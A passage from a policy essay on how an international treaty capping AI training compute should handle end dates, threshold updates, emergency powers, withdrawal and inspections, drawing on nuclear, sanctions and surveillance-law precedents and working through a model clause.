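A related draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes to the other extreme. Under its *Article XIV*, every state in the treaty must accept an amendment to the main text, so any one of them could block it. A change recommended by the executive council passes unless a state objects within 90 days. This treats silence as consent to a new rule, whereas Madison wanted silence to count as consent to existing rules.

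Finke is unusual in recommending an end date. The proposed agreement would cap computing power for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke wants the members to decide this themselves, because an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too strict or too lax for some of them. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stated what had to be achieved before it could end.

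The research task makes sense, but letting the limits expire by default is dangerous. If governments still disagreed after seven years about what would make advanced AI safe, the limits would end, even though that disagreement would be a reason to keep them. A state that wanted no limits would only have to reject every proposal. Finke suggests that approval by some of the members could be enough, which would help, depending on which members they were.

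Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has drawbacks. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse could prepare for it, and lobbyists could organise around the expiry date. The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. If the builders matched the fastest construction time so far, a member that gave notice the day construction began would be free of the treaty when the data centre opened.

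### One clause, worked through

The cases suggest separating the limits, the numbers that define them and the body that enforces them, which most drafts treat together. The following clause, for an imaginary authority with thirty members, gives each a different duration.

1. *The limits on AI training have unlimited duration.*
2. *At least once a year, the Technical Panel shall propose new thresholds. A lower threshold takes effect after sixty days unless two thirds of the members reject it. No proposal may lower it more than tenfold, and a higher threshold needs the approval of two thirds.*
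3. *The Director serves a single term of four years. An emergency order lapses after thirty days unless a majority of the members extend it, once, for ninety days.*
4. *In the third year, or as soon as an AI system meets the criteria in Annex B, the members shall decide by simple majority whether to keep the Authority or replace it. The limits continue in either case.*
5. *If the Agreement ends or a party leaves, the limits, inspections and chip registers continue to apply for two years.*

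The North Korea sanctions support the rule that limits continue by default, and New START shows the danger of letting them expire by default. The disarmament record since 1995 is a reason for caution, because countries without an AI industry could lose their bargaining power as the non-nuclear states did. Anything they want in return, such as access to the benefits of AI, should be in the treaty from the start.

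Review conferences on nuclear weapons have shown that a yearly review of thresholds would achieve little if it needed consensus. The clause therefore puts the burden on members who object, as snapback did in the Iran deal. Twenty of the thirty members would have to reject a lower threshold, so no single state could keep an outdated one. The tenfold limit lets the panel keep up with sixfold growth but stops it from banning ordinary computing in one step. Iran's case also shows the weakness of this method, because Russia and China have refused to accept that the sanctions are back. A threshold that took effect over the objections of the United States or China might not hold either.

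The uses of Section 702 that Snowden revealed are the best argument for ending emergency powers quickly. The clause allows only one extension because Parliament kept renewing Britain's "temporary" terrorism law. If the director cut a threshold overnight after a dangerous discovery, the order could last 120 days, long enough for the panel to propose an ordinary change and for the sixty days to pass. MIRI's draft has a similar thirty-day rule, but it would let the United States or China end the measure on day 31 by withholding its approval.

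A fixed term for the leader carries a different risk, because governments that want to paralyse the authority can refuse to agree on a successor, much as they have kept the Iran sanctions panel without members. A deputy should take over automatically if the term ends with no successor agreed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1995 decision is a precedent for a vote on the whole body that cannot end the limits. The UN's cyber groups are a precedent for replacing one format with another. The independent review that Texas holds before the vote is also worth copying. Section 702 is the main warning, because it shows that when a vote matters, people can threaten to block renewal to win concessions. That threat would at least be weaker here, because the limits would stay in force whatever the outcome.

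A simple majority removes most of the problem that Jefferson and Madison argued about. If all thirty members vote, the default decides the outcome only in a 15–15 tie. The authority would stay until its replacement was ready, as Intelsat's interim arrangements did. To stop the authority from delaying the transition, the treaty could limit its powers to inspection after a year.

If inspections continued after an agreement ended, members would keep getting the kind of information that the United States and Russia lost when New START's verification broke down. The Iran deal would have kept some monitoring for years after its main limits ended. Finke mentions a stricter precedent in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out stays bound until the war is over. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it is hard to know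 whether states would follow the rule. Russia stopped New START inspections while the treaty was still in force, which makes it doubtful that a state would admit inspectors after leaving an agreement.

Two years is twice the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt data centre. Kokotajlo would go further and have countries destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that a new race would start roughly where the old one stopped. That would deal with the problem of accumulated chips that Forethought raises, though not with accumulated knowledge. Governments would also have to destroy some of their most valuable property when they trust each other least. The arrangement would have to let each side disable the other's new sites without its cooperation.

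The United States and China might insist on vetoes instead of these majority rules, but drafters could still choose which decisions the vetoes cover. A veto over raising the threshold would make the limits hard to loosen, while a veto over continuing the treaty would let either country end them. Each country would probably ask for both, and the other members should resist the veto over continuation much harder.

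### What each side can still argue

Supporters of permanence can argue that this clause gives members almost everything an end date would. Members can update the numbers, replace the director and get rid of a bad authority without putting the limits at risk. On this view, a sunset clause on the limits would add only the chance that no limits remain, and with AI that mistake may be impossible to correct.

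Supporters of expiry can answer that the limits themselves might be wrong. A ban written in 2027 would rest on guesses made that year, and the states and companies it favoured would defend it long after the reasons for it had gone. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate its risk of bad lock-in, which they say includes a stable global dictatorship, as medium. Governments might also sign a five-year agreement much sooner than a permanent one, which they might refuse altogether.

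They can also point out that a treaty with no end date may still fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that its deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year. Adding one renewal vote with a 95 per cent chance of success would raise the ten-year figure only to about 51 per cent, if the two risks are independent. On these numbers, whether the treaty has an end date matters less than what happens after it fails.

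The reply depends heavily on the assumed 95 per cent chance that the renewal vote succeeds. If the chance were only 70 per cent, the ten-year risk would be about 64 per cent. A 95 per cent chance is plausible for a majority vote on limits that most members want, but much too optimistic if the United States and China can each veto the renewal and one of them thinks it is about to win the AI race.
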